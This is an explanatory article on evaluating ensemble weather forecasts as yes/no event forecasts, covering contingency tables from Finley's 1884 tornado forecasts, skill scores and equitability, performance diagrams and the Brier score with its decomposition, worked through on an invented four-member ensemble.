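# Evaluating ensemble forecasts as event forecasts: contingency tables, the Brier score, reliability diagrams and ROC curves

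## How an ensemble becomes an event forecast

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same quantity for the same time, such as tomorrow's rainfall in one town. Each forecast is called a member, and M is the number of members. An event forecast concerns only whether something will happen, such as more than 50 mm of rain falling in 24 hours. Every day, weather and flood services use the share of members in which an event occurs as its probability, and they can then apply a further rule to turn that probability into a warning.

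Meteorologists use the term "verification" for measuring forecast quality. To verify event forecasts, they rely mainly on the contingency table (which dates from 1884), the Brier score, the reliability diagram and the ROC curve. These tools measure different things and can rank two forecasting systems differently, especially when the event is rare.

### Why forecasters run a model many times

A weather model starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere based on observations from around the world, and computes how that state will change. The analysis always contains errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, an error too small for a forecaster to notice can become large within days. A single run doesn't show whether this has happened. The usual remedy, described in the World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting*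 (2012), is to make very small changes to the analysis and run the model again from each altered start, often with slight changes to the model's physics as well. If the runs stay close together, forecasters can be confident in the forecast. If some runs develop a major storm and others a weak depression, the proportion with the storm is an estimate of its probability.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began operational forecasting in 1979 without any estimate of uncertainty and produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet*. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes the present ensemble, which has 50 members with perturbed initial conditions and one unperturbed control, so M = 51. It runs four times a day on a 9 km grid and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Computing demands have long kept ensembles to about this size, but that constraint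 is loosening. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes a 50-member machine-learning ensemble that needs little enough computing to run with many more members. Researchers can compare ensembles from different global centres through TIGGE, a shared archive. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) marked the archive's twentieth anniversary in October.

Forecasters treat the ensemble members as equally likely and give each one the same weight in the count. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* warns against looking for the best member and following it, since a member's success in the first 12 hours has little bearing on its skill in the same area beyond 48 hours.

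### Why users ask yes/no questions

Most people who use a forecast must decide whether to act. A road authority, for example, has to decide whether to send out gritting lorries, and a full distribution of possible temperatures helps only once somebody has turned it into that yes-or-no decision. WMO therefore recommends defining events by their consequences, such as ice forming on roads that would then need treatment.

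Aid agencies have written this kind of rule into funding agreements. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan for a United Nations pilot in Bangladesh, set aside US$5.34 million for floods on the Jamuna River. Money for preparation would be released when forecasts ten days ahead gave a probability above 50% that the flow at one gauging station would cross 100,000 cubic metres per second over a three-day period. Full use of the money required a second trigger, based on a five-day water-level forecast from a single model run. Because the rule was agreed in advance, nobody had to argue about what a probability meant while the river was rising.

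A forecast event needs a defined place and period as well as a quantity. WMO's test is whether one could easily measure afterwards if the event happened. "Heavy rain in Belgium" fails this test. "More than 40 mm in 24 hours" is better, but leaves open whether the rain must fall at one station, somewhere in the country or everywhere in it. This choice can change the probability greatly. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* illustrates this with a 10% risk at Brussels Airport and a 70% risk somewhere in Belgium, for the same amount of rain on the same day.

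A user also cannot work out one of these probabilities from the others. If rain has a 40% probability in one period and 20% in the next, the probability of rain in at least one of them can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many members have rain in both periods. The forecaster has to count the ensemble members in which the whole event, as the user defined it, occurs.

### Two thresholds

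In a hypothetical ensemble, four members forecast 12, 31, 58 and 95 mm of rain for the same town over the same 24 hours. The event is rain above 50 mm, so 50 mm is the event threshold, the value that defines the event. Whether each member forecasts the event is then a yes-or-no question, and the answers are no, no, yes and yes. The number of members beyond the threshold, k, is 2, and the total number of members, M, is 4, so the exceedance fraction k/M is 2/4 = 0.50. Forecasters interpret this fraction as the raw probability of the event.

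The mean of the four members is 49 mm. A forecaster using only the mean would answer no, although half of the members are above the threshold and one is far above it. The effect can be worse with maps. ECMWF describes a case in which every member has an intense low with gale-force winds, each in a different position, but the ensemble mean has only a shallow depression with weak winds.

A probability of 0.50 is not yet a warning. For that, the service needs a decision threshold, the probability (or number of members) at which it issues a yes forecast. A service that warns when at least half of the members have the event would warn in this case. One that requires three members out of four would not. Written out, the two steps are:

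k = number of members above the event threshold, and p = k/M

warning if p ≥ p\*, no warning if p < p\*

where p\* is the decision threshold. The event threshold applies to the observation too, which becomes 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, set up the problem in nearly the same way, except that their yes forecast requires a probability strictly above p\*. With four members this matters, because two out of four satisfies "at least 50%" and fails "more than 50%". With 51 members the two wordings come to the same thing, since no whole number of members is exactly half. The Bangladesh Red Crescent's flood plan, as the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, or IFRC, describes it, asks for at least 50% of 51 ensemble forecasts of river flow to cross the trigger level. In practice that means 26.

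The event threshold and the decision threshold are separate choices, and flood services have changed one while leaving the other alone. The 2020 Bangladesh pilot required a 50% probability of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years. *From Inception to Impact* (2025), a World Food Programme presentation on ten years of such schemes in the country, gives a later trigger with the same probability but a once-in-ten-years flow, which is a rarer flood. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) instead raised its decision threshold. An older EFAS rule required a 30% probability of crossing the once-in-five-years level in three consecutive model runs, with support from a single-run forecast. The guide to the version released in February 2026 keeps the five-year level but requires 50% of the total forecast probability, so the forecasts must agree more about the same flood. Where p\*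 should lie depends on how much harm a missed event does the user compared with a needless action.

WMO points out that the raw probability k/M is not a true probability in the statistician's sense, and that it relies on the model producing the event about as often as the real atmosphere does. An event that appears in none of 51 members may still happen, because a small sample can miss an outcome with a real chance of occurring.

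### Absolute and relative event thresholds

A threshold of 50 mm is absolute, meaning that it is the same everywhere. Baggio and Muzy list typical examples from warning systems: temperatures above 30°C, more than 30 mm of rain in an hour, and winds above 90 km/h. Such thresholds suit users whose losses depend on the quantity itself, such as the operator of a crane with a rated wind limit.

A relative event threshold is defined by its position in the local climate, such as the 99th percentile of daily rainfall, which is the amount that 99% of days at a station do not exceed. That amount might be 20 mm at a dry station and 150 mm at a wet one. The once-in-five-years flow that flood services use is also a relative threshold, but at a single gauge one can convert it to an absolute figure, as the Bangladesh pilot did with its 100,000 cubic metres per second. Forecasting centres check their ensembles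 against both kinds of threshold. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* shows diagrams for daily rain above 1, 5, 10 and 20 mm, and for temperatures more than 4°C or 8°C away from normal.

The choice of threshold affects evaluation mainly by changing how often the event occurs. If the threshold is the local 99th percentile, the event occurs in 1% of cases at every station. With an absolute threshold of 50 mm, one station may have several events a year and another none in a decade, so a verification over both mostly evaluates forecasts for the wet one. Relative thresholds can be ambiguous, because a percentile depends on which cases are ranked. Baggio and Muzy ranked only wet hours. It rained in about 8% of hours in the French data they used, so rain exceeded the wet-hour median in about 4% of all hours.

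Relative thresholds can also compensate for some model errors. A model with a coarse grid tends to underestimate extremes, and may rarely produce 50 mm where the real atmosphere does. The forecaster can instead compare each member with the model's own 90th percentile, and treat a member that exceeds it as forecasting that the observed 90th percentile will be exceeded. WMO calls this quantile matching. It requires a long record of the model's forecasts, which usually means running the current model on many past cases.

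### What a threshold discards

A yes/no answer doesn't record how far a value is from the threshold. An ensemble of 49, 49, 51 and 51 mm has the same exceedance fraction as the earlier ensemble of 12, 31, 58 and 95 mm, though a total close to 50 mm is nearly certain in the first and anything from a damp day to a flood is possible in the second. Observations lose the same information, since a day with 51 mm counts as an event and a day with 49 mm does not, even though the two would do much the same damage.

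The probability also doesn't show why the forecast is uncertain. ECMWF notes that a 25% probability of more than 5 mm of rain might reflect scattered showers, or doubt about when a band of frontal rain will arrive. A forecaster would handle these situations differently, but both enter the verification record as 0.25.

Baggio and Muzy tried to quantify the loss by comparing two ways of training a statistical model to forecast an event. One model is trained only on past yes/no outcomes. The other is trained on the measured amounts to predict the whole distribution of wind speed or rainfall, and the forecaster applies the event threshold at the end. In an idealised case, with a bell-shaped distribution of known and constant width, the ratio of the second model's squared error to the first's shrinks in proportion to p ln(1/p) as the event becomes rarer, where p is the frequency of the event.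 That expression falls from 0.23 at p = 0.1 to 0.007 at p = 0.001. The ratio shrinks because every case provides information for the model trained on amounts, while the information available to the yes/no model is roughly proportional to the small number of events.

Real wind and rain do not obey those assumptions, so the formula should not be taken literally for them. Still, when Baggio and Muzy trained neural networks on data from more than 260 stations in south-eastern France, learning from amounts again had a larger advantage at rarer thresholds. Their result applies to training, whereas an ensemble keeps its full amounts until somebody counts the members and so avoids this loss. But anyone who verifies the ensemble on yes/no outcomes faces a similar shortage of events.

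### Why one case is not enough

In *Ensemble Verification I*, Leutbecher (2024) asks trainees at ECMWF whether an ensemble forecast that gave rain a 10% probability was good if it then rained, and offers the answers "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Only "I don't know" is defensible, because the forecast is a distribution and the observation is a single value. Rain is possible under a forecast of 10% or 90%, and after it falls we still don't know any more precisely what the distribution should have been.

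WMO gives the example of a forecast of a 30% probability of more than 10 mm of rain on a day when 1 mm falls. That forecast is neither right nor wrong, because a single case can disprove only a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It means that about 30 out of 100 such forecasts should be followed by more than 10 mm. WMO also advises forecasters not to claim success when an event they called likely occurs, because they will not want to be judged the same way when an event they called unlikely occurs.

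Verification therefore needs a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. For an ensemble, Leutbecher arranges this record in M + 1 rows, one for each possible number of members that predict the event, and counts in each row how often the event occurred. The table below does this for 1,000 invented forecasts from a four-member ensemble, with the event occurring in 100 cases. Modern centres run far more members, but using four keeps the arithmetic short enough to check by hand.

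| Members with the event, k | Exceedance fraction, k/M | Forecasts | Events | Non-events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 700 | 14 | 686 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 160 | 24 | 136 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 80 | 28 | 52 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.70 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.10 |

In each row, the observed frequency is the number of events divided by the number of forecasts. It varies more by chance when the row has few forecasts. The bottom row has only 20, so its observed frequency of 0.70 would typically vary by about 0.10 in either direction from one sample to another.

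### Calibration, discrimination and skill

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurred, here 100/1,000 = 0.10. A forecaster with no model could forecast the event's long-run frequency every day. This is the climatological forecast, and it is a constant 0.10 if the table is typical of the long run.

Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is agreement between the forecast probabilities and how often the event occurs when those probabilities are issued. UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a training course for forecasters, gives the example that when an ensemble puts the chance of more than half an inch of rain at 50%, that much rain should fall half the time. The ensemble in the table is not calibrated. The event followed 35% of its 0.50 forecasts and 50% of its 0.75 forecasts, and it occurred 14 times when no member had predicted it. Raw ensembles often err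 in this direction, with low probabilities too low and high ones too high.

Perfect calibration is easy to achieve and may be of little use. The climatological forecast is perfectly calibrated as long as the climate is stable: it is 0.10 every day, and the event occurs on 10% of days. But it lacks discrimination, the ability of forecasts to differ between cases with the event and cases without it. In Leutbecher's account, calibration concerns how often the event occurred among cases with a given forecast probability, while discrimination concerns what the forecast probabilities were when the event occurred and when it did not. In the table, 686 of the 900 non-events had no member above the event threshold, compared with only 14 of the 100 events, so this ensemble discriminates between them. The climatological forecast would have been 0.10 for every case in both groups.

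An ensemble can be well calibrated but poor at separating events from non-events, or the reverse. If a forecaster relabelled the five rows of the table 0.02, 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on this record. They would separate events from non-events exactly as well as before, because every case would stay in its row and the rows would stay in the same order.

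A measure of forecast quality also needs something to compare with. In a desert, a forecast of clear skies is nearly always accurate and, as Leutbecher remarks, can be of little value. Skill scores deal with this by setting the forecast against a reference, often the climatological forecast:

skill score = (S − S_ref) / (S_perfect − S_ref)

Here S is the forecast's result on the chosen measure, S_ref is the reference's result on the same cases, and S_perfect is a perfect forecast's result. Suppose a temperature forecast has an average error of 3°C and the reference has one of 4°C. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, so the skill score is (3 − 4)/(0 − 4) = 0.25, meaning that the forecast removes a quarter of the reference's error. The score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only equals the reference, and negative for one that does worse. The same forecast would score lower against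 a stronger reference, such as last year's version of the model, so a skill score means little unless one knows the reference.

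## Contingency tables since 1884

### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, measured the success of his forecasts without a reference. From March to May 1884 he forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He published the results that July and reported success rates above 95%. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) traces the beginnings of forecast verification to the replies to this publication, and pools Finley's figures into one table.

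| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

This is a contingency table, which counts cases by what the forecaster predicted and what happened. Its four cells are the hits (28), the false alarms (72), the misses (23) and the correct rejections (2,680). Finley's success rate is the proportion correct, which is the sum of hits and correct rejections divided by the number of forecasts (2,708/2,803, or 96.6%).

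Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Finley was right 44 fewer times. A forecaster can beat a constant "no" on this measure only by having more hits than false alarms, because each hit adds one correct forecast and each false alarm takes one away. Finley did so in one part of his record, the eight-hour forecasts for May, when eight of his ten tornado forecasts verified. He was right 98.6% of the time in that part, compared with 97.5% for a constant "no".

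The observations were also doubtful. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly within the district during the forecast period. He thought his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. He forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as people reported, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considers the sparse network the most likely reason. If so, some of the 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported.

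### The replies of 1884

A month after Finley's article, a letter in *Science* signed "G" objected that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average at least 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that "G" was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, but knows of no evidence. Gilbert replied under his own name in September, in *Finley's Tornado Predictions*. The passages in Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, show that he found the forecasts' progress encouraging but objected to adding up successes with rare and frequent events as though they were equally difficult.

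Murphy describes two measures that Gilbert proposed. The first leaves out the correct rejections and divides the hits by all cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. Gilbert saw that, for the same skill, this ratio would still be higher for common events than for rare ones, because some hits are luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 cases, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert's second measure subtracts these chance hits from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216. Beh points out that statisticians now calculate expected counts in contingency tables in the same way, and usually credit the idea to Francis Galton, who published it eight years after Gilbert.

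The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different approach in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He imagined that an infallible witness had answered a share i of the questions and that an ignorant one had answered the rest, saying "yes" with a fixed frequency j whatever was about to happen. Beh gives the resulting equations. In terms of the hit rate H (hits divided by observed events) and the false alarm rate F (false alarms divided by observed non-events), two of them are:

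H = i + (1 − i)j

F = (1 − i)j

Subtracting the second from the first gives i = H − F. For Finley this is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His record was therefore as good as if he had known the answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, saying "tornado" in about one guess out of 18. The statistician William Youden arrived at the same measure in 1950 while studying medical diagnosis.

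In 1888 the mathematician Myrick Doolittle corrected Finley's own measure, the proportion correct, for the number of forecasts that would be right by chance. The corrected score was 0.355. According to Murphy, Doolittle denied that the corrected measure had any scientific value and complained that removing the effect of chance from such a mixed percentage only made its worthlessness less apparent. Forecasters now widely use it as the Heidke skill score, named after Heidke, who proposed it again in 1926.

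### The standard measures

An ensemble produces a table like Finley's once a service sets a decision threshold. Suppose a service using the invented four-member ensemble warns when at least two members forecast the event, so that k ≥ 2 and p\* = 0.50. The rows with two, three and four members are then warnings, which give 28 + 20 + 14 = 62 hits and 52 + 20 + 6 = 78 false alarms. The other two rows give 14 + 24 = 38 misses and 686 + 136 = 822 correct rejections.

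In the formulas below, a is the number of hits, b of false alarms, c of misses, d of correct rejections and n of all cases. The number of hits expected by chance is r = (a + b)(a + c)/n, and the number of hits and correct rejections together expected by chance is e = r + (c + d)(b + d)/n.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Finley | Ensemble, k ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | (a + d)/n | What share of all forecasts was right? | 0.966 | 0.884 |
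| Hit rate, H | a/(a + c) | What share of events had a warning? | 0.549 | 0.620 |
| False alarm rate, F | b/(b + d) | What share of non-events had a warning? | 0.026 | 0.087 |
| False alarm ratio | b/(a + b) | What share of warnings was false? | 0.720 | 0.557 |
| Frequency bias | (a + b)/(a + c) | How many warnings were there per event? | 1.96 | 1.40 |
| Critical success index | a/(a + b + c) | Of the cases with a warning, an event or both, what share were hits? | 0.228 | 0.348 |
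| Gilbert skill score | (a − r)/(a + b + c − r) | What is that share without the hits expected by chance? | 0.216 | 0.293 |
| Peirce skill score | H − F | How much likelier was a warning before an event than before a non-event? | 0.523 | 0.533 |
| Heidke skill score | (a + d − e)/(n − e) | How far did the forecasts get from chance towards perfection? | 0.355 | 0.453 |

The proportion correct is misleading for the ensemble, as it was for Finley's forecasts. The ensemble scores 0.884, lower than the 0.900 it would get by never warning, because it produced 78 false alarms and only 62 hits in 1,000 cases. Yet the service warned before 62% of events and only 9% of non-events, so its warnings contained information.

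The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio are easy to confuse. The rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of non-events, while the ratio divides the same number by the number of warnings. Finley's 72 false alarms are 2.6% of the non-events and 72% of his tornado forecasts. A resident deciding whether to take a warning seriously needs the ratio. The two measures also share an abbreviation in the literature. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for the rate in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, while Camporeale and Berger (2025) use it for the ratio in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*.

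A frequency bias of 1 means only that there were as many warnings as events. A forecaster who issued 51 warnings for 51 tornadoes, all on the wrong days, would have a frequency bias of 1 and no hits.

The critical success index is useful when nobody can sensibly count the correct rejections. Their number depends on how finely one divides the map and the calendar, since cutting each district in half would add thousands of easy "no tornado" cases. But the counts in the other cells also depend on the district boundaries. Murphy reports that George Curtis verified Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and found a critical success index of 0.21, which rose to 0.40 when he took adjacent districts into account. Curtis concluded that fixed districts were unsuitable and proposed that the forecaster instead place a rectangle of 400 by 600 miles on the map each day.

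The Gilbert and Heidke scores always rank forecasts in the same order. If G is the Gilbert score, the Heidke score is 2G/(1 + G), which rises whenever G does, so reporting both adds no information. The Peirce score can rank forecasts differently, because it gives hits and false alarms different weights.

Several measures have more than one name because later meteorologists reinvented them. Gilbert's first ratio was reinvented as the threat score in 1949 and as the critical success index in 1975, and his second is also called the equitable threat score. The Peirce score is also called the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant and the true skill statistic. Stephenson uses "Gilbert skill score" for the critical success index, so it is safer to identify a measure by its formula than by its name.

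For a given number of cases, reconstructing the whole table takes three numbers, such as the frequency bias, H and F. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen argued in 1893 that expressing the worth of a forecast in a single figure was almost as impossible as doing so for a person or a nation. He preferred to compare what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "yes" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no" forecasts. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown (2002) argues for using several measures because a higher hit rate usually comes with more false alarms. She also warns against comparing false alarm ratios or critical success indices between places with different base rates.

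### Hedging and equitability

A forecaster hedges by issuing a forecast that differs from his or her real judgement in order to get a better score. Stephenson applied this to Finley's record by supposing that Finley had tossed a coin before each tornado forecast and issued it only if the coin came up heads. About half of his hits would have become misses, and about half of his false alarms would have become correct rejections, leaving 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct rejections.

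Dropping half the warnings at random would have helped nobody in the 18 districts, since the number of tornadoes with a warning falls from 28 to 14. But the proportion correct rises from 0.966 to 0.974, and the frequency bias becomes a perfect 1.00. The critical success index falls from 0.228 to 0.159. The Peirce score, H − F, falls from 0.523 to 0.261 because dropping half the warnings halves both H and F.

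The critical success index can be hedged in the other direction, by warning more often. A service with no skill has an index of 0 if it never warns. If it issued 140 warnings at random in the 1,000 cases of the ensemble example, it could expect 14 hits and an index of about 14/226 = 0.06. If it warned every time, it would have 100 hits and 900 false alarms, and its index would be 0.10, the base rate. A service with no skill therefore gets its best index by always warning. Always warning also guarantees a hit rate of 1, and never warning guarantees a false alarm rate of 0, so neither rate means much without the other.

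In 1992, Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed that scores should be equitable, meaning that every forecast without skill has the same expected score, whether the forecaster always says yes, always says no or chooses at random in any proportion. The Peirce score, H − F, is equitable. A forecaster who always warns has H = F = 1, one who never warns has H = F = 0, and one who warns at random can expect H and F to be equal, so the expected score is 0 in every case. Stephenson credits Gandin and Murphy with showing that, for yes/no forecasts, the Peirce score is the only equitable linear score, where a linear score is a weighted sum of the table's four cells.

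The equitable threat score is only approximately equitable. In a record of two cases with one event, a forecaster who places one warning at random scores 1 if the warning is a hit and −1/3 if it is not, so the average is 1/3 instead of the 0 that an equitable score would give. The Peirce score would be 1 or −1, which averages to 0. The discrepancy is negligible in a record as long as Finley's.

A score of 0 on an equitable measure means that a forecast did as well as chance, which is easy to beat. Camporeale and Berger turned 26 years of official US probabilities of solar flares into yes/no forecasts and applied most of the same measures. Flares of the strongest class occurred on 254 of 9,828 days, so someone who never forecast one would have been right 97.4% of the time, much as with Finley's tornadoes. For a harder test, they compared the official forecasts with simple rules such as persistence,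 which assumes that the coming days will be like today. The official forecasts did no better than these rules. Because flares come in clusters, persistence has some skill, and a forecast can have a Peirce score well above 0 without being better than persistence.

### One table for each decision threshold

Finley had one table because he gave only yes/no forecasts. An ensemble gives a different table for each decision threshold, and Pic and colleagues write out the general form. Changing the threshold moves cases between the "yes" and "no" rows but leaves the events and the base rate the same. With M members there are M possible rules of the form "warn if at least k members predict the event", apart from always warning and never warning, so the four-member ensemble has four tables.

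| Warn if | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Frequency bias | Proportion correct | Critical success index | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k ≥ 1 | 86 | 214 | 14 | 686 | 3.00 | 0.772 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| k ≥ 2 | 62 | 78 | 38 | 822 | 1.40 | 0.884 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| k ≥ 3 | 34 | 26 | 66 | 874 | 0.60 | 0.908 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| k = 4 | 14 | 6 | 86 | 894 | 0.20 | 0.908 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

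For the same ensemble on the same 1,000 occasions, the Peirce score is highest if the service warns whenever at least one member forecasts the event. The critical success index, the Gilbert score and the Heidke score are highest if the service requires at least two members, and the proportion correct is highest if it requires at least three or four.

Lowering the threshold from two members to one adds warnings in 160 cases, 24 with the event and 136 without. The new hits raise the Peirce score by 24/100 = 0.24 and the new false alarms lower it by 136/900 = 0.15, so the score goes up. Each false alarm lowers the score by only a ninth of what a hit adds, because there are nine times as many non-events as events. In general, extra warnings raise the Peirce score whenever the event's frequency in those cases exceeds the base rate. Here the frequency is 15% and the base rate is 10%.

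For the critical success index, the same change adds 24 to the numerator and 136 to the denominator, turning 62/178 into 86/314. The index rises only if the ratio of new hits to new false alarms exceeds the previous index. Here the ratio is 0.18 and the index was 0.35, so the index falls. The condition for the proportion correct is stricter: it rises only if more than half of the extra warnings are hits. The 40 cases with exactly three members split into 20 events and 20 non-events, so the last two rows of the table have the same proportion correct, 0.908.

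A service judged by its Peirce score thus has a reason to issue three warnings for every event, and one judged by the proportion correct has a reason to issue no warning before at least two-thirds of events. Equitability doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only forecasts without skill. Because the score depends on the warning threshold, a single table evaluates an ensemble together with its warning rule. If two centres publish critical success indices for warnings at 50%, the better ensemble may have the lower index because that threshold suits it less well.

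### The performance diagram

In 2009 Paul Roebber published a diagram that shows four of these measures as a single point. The horizontal axis is the success ratio, which is 1 minus the false alarm ratio, or the share of warnings followed by the event. The vertical axis is the hit rate. The other two measures follow from these:

frequency bias = H/(success ratio)

1/(critical success index) = 1/(success ratio) + 1/H − 1

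Points with the same frequency bias therefore lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner, and points with the same critical success index lie on a curve. NOAA's *plot performance diagram*, a guide to plotting software, draws the bias lines dashed and the index curves solid. A perfect forecast is in the top right corner. On the diagonal, there are as many warnings as events. The Australian research centre CAWCR describes a move at 45 degrees towards the top right as the best kind of improvement, because the service detects more events and issues fewer false warnings without changing its bias.

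Finley's forecasts are at a success ratio of 0.28 and a hit rate of 0.55. The four rules for the ensemble run from the upper left to the lower right, at (0.29, 0.86), (0.44, 0.62), (0.57, 0.34) and (0.70, 0.14). The diagonal passes between the second and the third, so no rule based on a whole number of members gives exactly as many warnings as events. The second point is on the highest index curve. Machine-learning researchers plot the same two quantities with the axes swapped, and call the success ratio "precision" and the hit rate "recall".

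A point alone does not show how uncertain it is. Roebber's method, as CAWCR explains it, draws 1,000 new samples of the same size and uses cross-hairs to mark the middle 95% of the results. Finley's record has only 51 tornadoes, and Stephenson calculates a 95% interval of about 0.13 on either side of Finley's hit rate of 0.55.

The diagram leaves out the correct rejections, so it cannot show the false alarm rate. Warnings issued at random have an expected success ratio equal to the base rate, however many there are, which is 0.02 for Finley and 0.10 for the ensemble. At k ≥ 2 the ensemble is closer than Finley's forecasts to the corner for a perfect forecast, but its success ratio is only 4.4 times its base rate, compared with 15 times for Finley's. To show skill on the diagram, one has to plot a reference forecast for the same cases beside the point.

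## The Brier score and its three parts

### Brier's proposal

A contingency table ignores differences between probabilities on the same side of the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, the four-member ensemble's forecasts of 0.50 and 1.00 both count as "yes", although the event followed 35% of the former and 70% of the latter. Yes/no scoring also gives forecasters a reason to hide their doubts. A forecaster judged by the number of correct forecasts should say "no rain" whenever they think the chance of rain is 30%.

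Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to remove that incentive. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather. He looked for a scheme that would not influence them in any undesirable way, and argued that one was possible if they stated probabilities. In its present form, his score is the mean squared error of those probabilities:

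BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every category, including "no rain". With two categories, the two squared errors are equal, so his score is twice today's score and runs from 0 to 2. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. On today's scale, the two scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

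Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, but Brier also sorted a longer series of 85 forecasts by probability. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that matching the observed frequencies would not be enough to make forecasts useful, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster can give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

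### Why the score is proper

A score is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q but issues the probability p. The squared error will be (1 − p)² if the event occurs and p² if it does not, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

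The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast p. The term (p − q)² is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise, so issuing any probability other than the one the forecaster believes makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes 0.30 can expect a score of 0.21 by issuing 0.30, but 0.25 by issuing 0.50 and 0.30 by issuing 0.

Squaring the error is essential here. If the score were the distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 from a forecast of 0.30 but only 0.30 from a forecast of 0, and would do best to rule out rain. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that this linear score favours a forecast of 0 or 1 unless the forecaster believes the probability is exactly one-half.

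Jolliffe and Stephenson's main result is that a proper score cannot also be equitable, at least if it is an average of separate scores for each forecast. The Brier score is not equitable because forecasts without skill can get different scores. With a base rate of 0.10, always forecasting 0.10 gives a score of 0.09, while always forecasting 0.50 gives 0.25. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider properness more fundamental and equitability largely irrelevant for probability forecasts, but without equitability, no single score indicates a lack of skill.

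The Brier score is also proportional to the average loss of users who make yes/no decisions and whose decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Murphy's decomposition

In the running example, the squared errors of the 1,000 forecasts add up to 74.5, so the Brier score is 0.0745. The score alone does not show whether the ensemble's probabilities are wrong or merely vague. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) credits Sanders with first splitting the score, into two parts. Murphy (1973) introduced the standard three-part version in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. Murphy's derivation was long, with repeated quadratic equations and geometrical arguments, but the equation for properness gives a shorter one.

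Take one row of the table, in which all n_k forecasts have the same probability p_k and the event followed a share o_k of them. The mean squared error in that row is o_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − o_k)p_k². This is the left side of the earlier equation with o_k in place of q, so it equals

(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

Averaging over the rows, with each row weighted by its share of the forecasts, gives Sanders's two parts. One is the squared error of the probabilities themselves. The other is the variance of the outcomes within the rows. If s is the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes together is s(1 − s), and it is the sum of the variance within the rows and the variance between them. The variance within the rows is therefore s(1 − s) minus the variance between them, and the whole score becomes

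BS = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − s)² + s(1 − s)

or, in words, reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability term measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a large value means poor reliability. The resolution term measures how far the observed frequencies are from the base rate, and a large value is good. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event occurred, so no forecaster can change it. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event occurs half the time. For an event with a base rate of 1%, it is 0.0099. A constant forecast of 1% would get that same Brier score, so a low score for a rare event is not evidence of skill.

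| Exceedance fraction | Forecasts | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors | Reliability × 1,000 | Resolution × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
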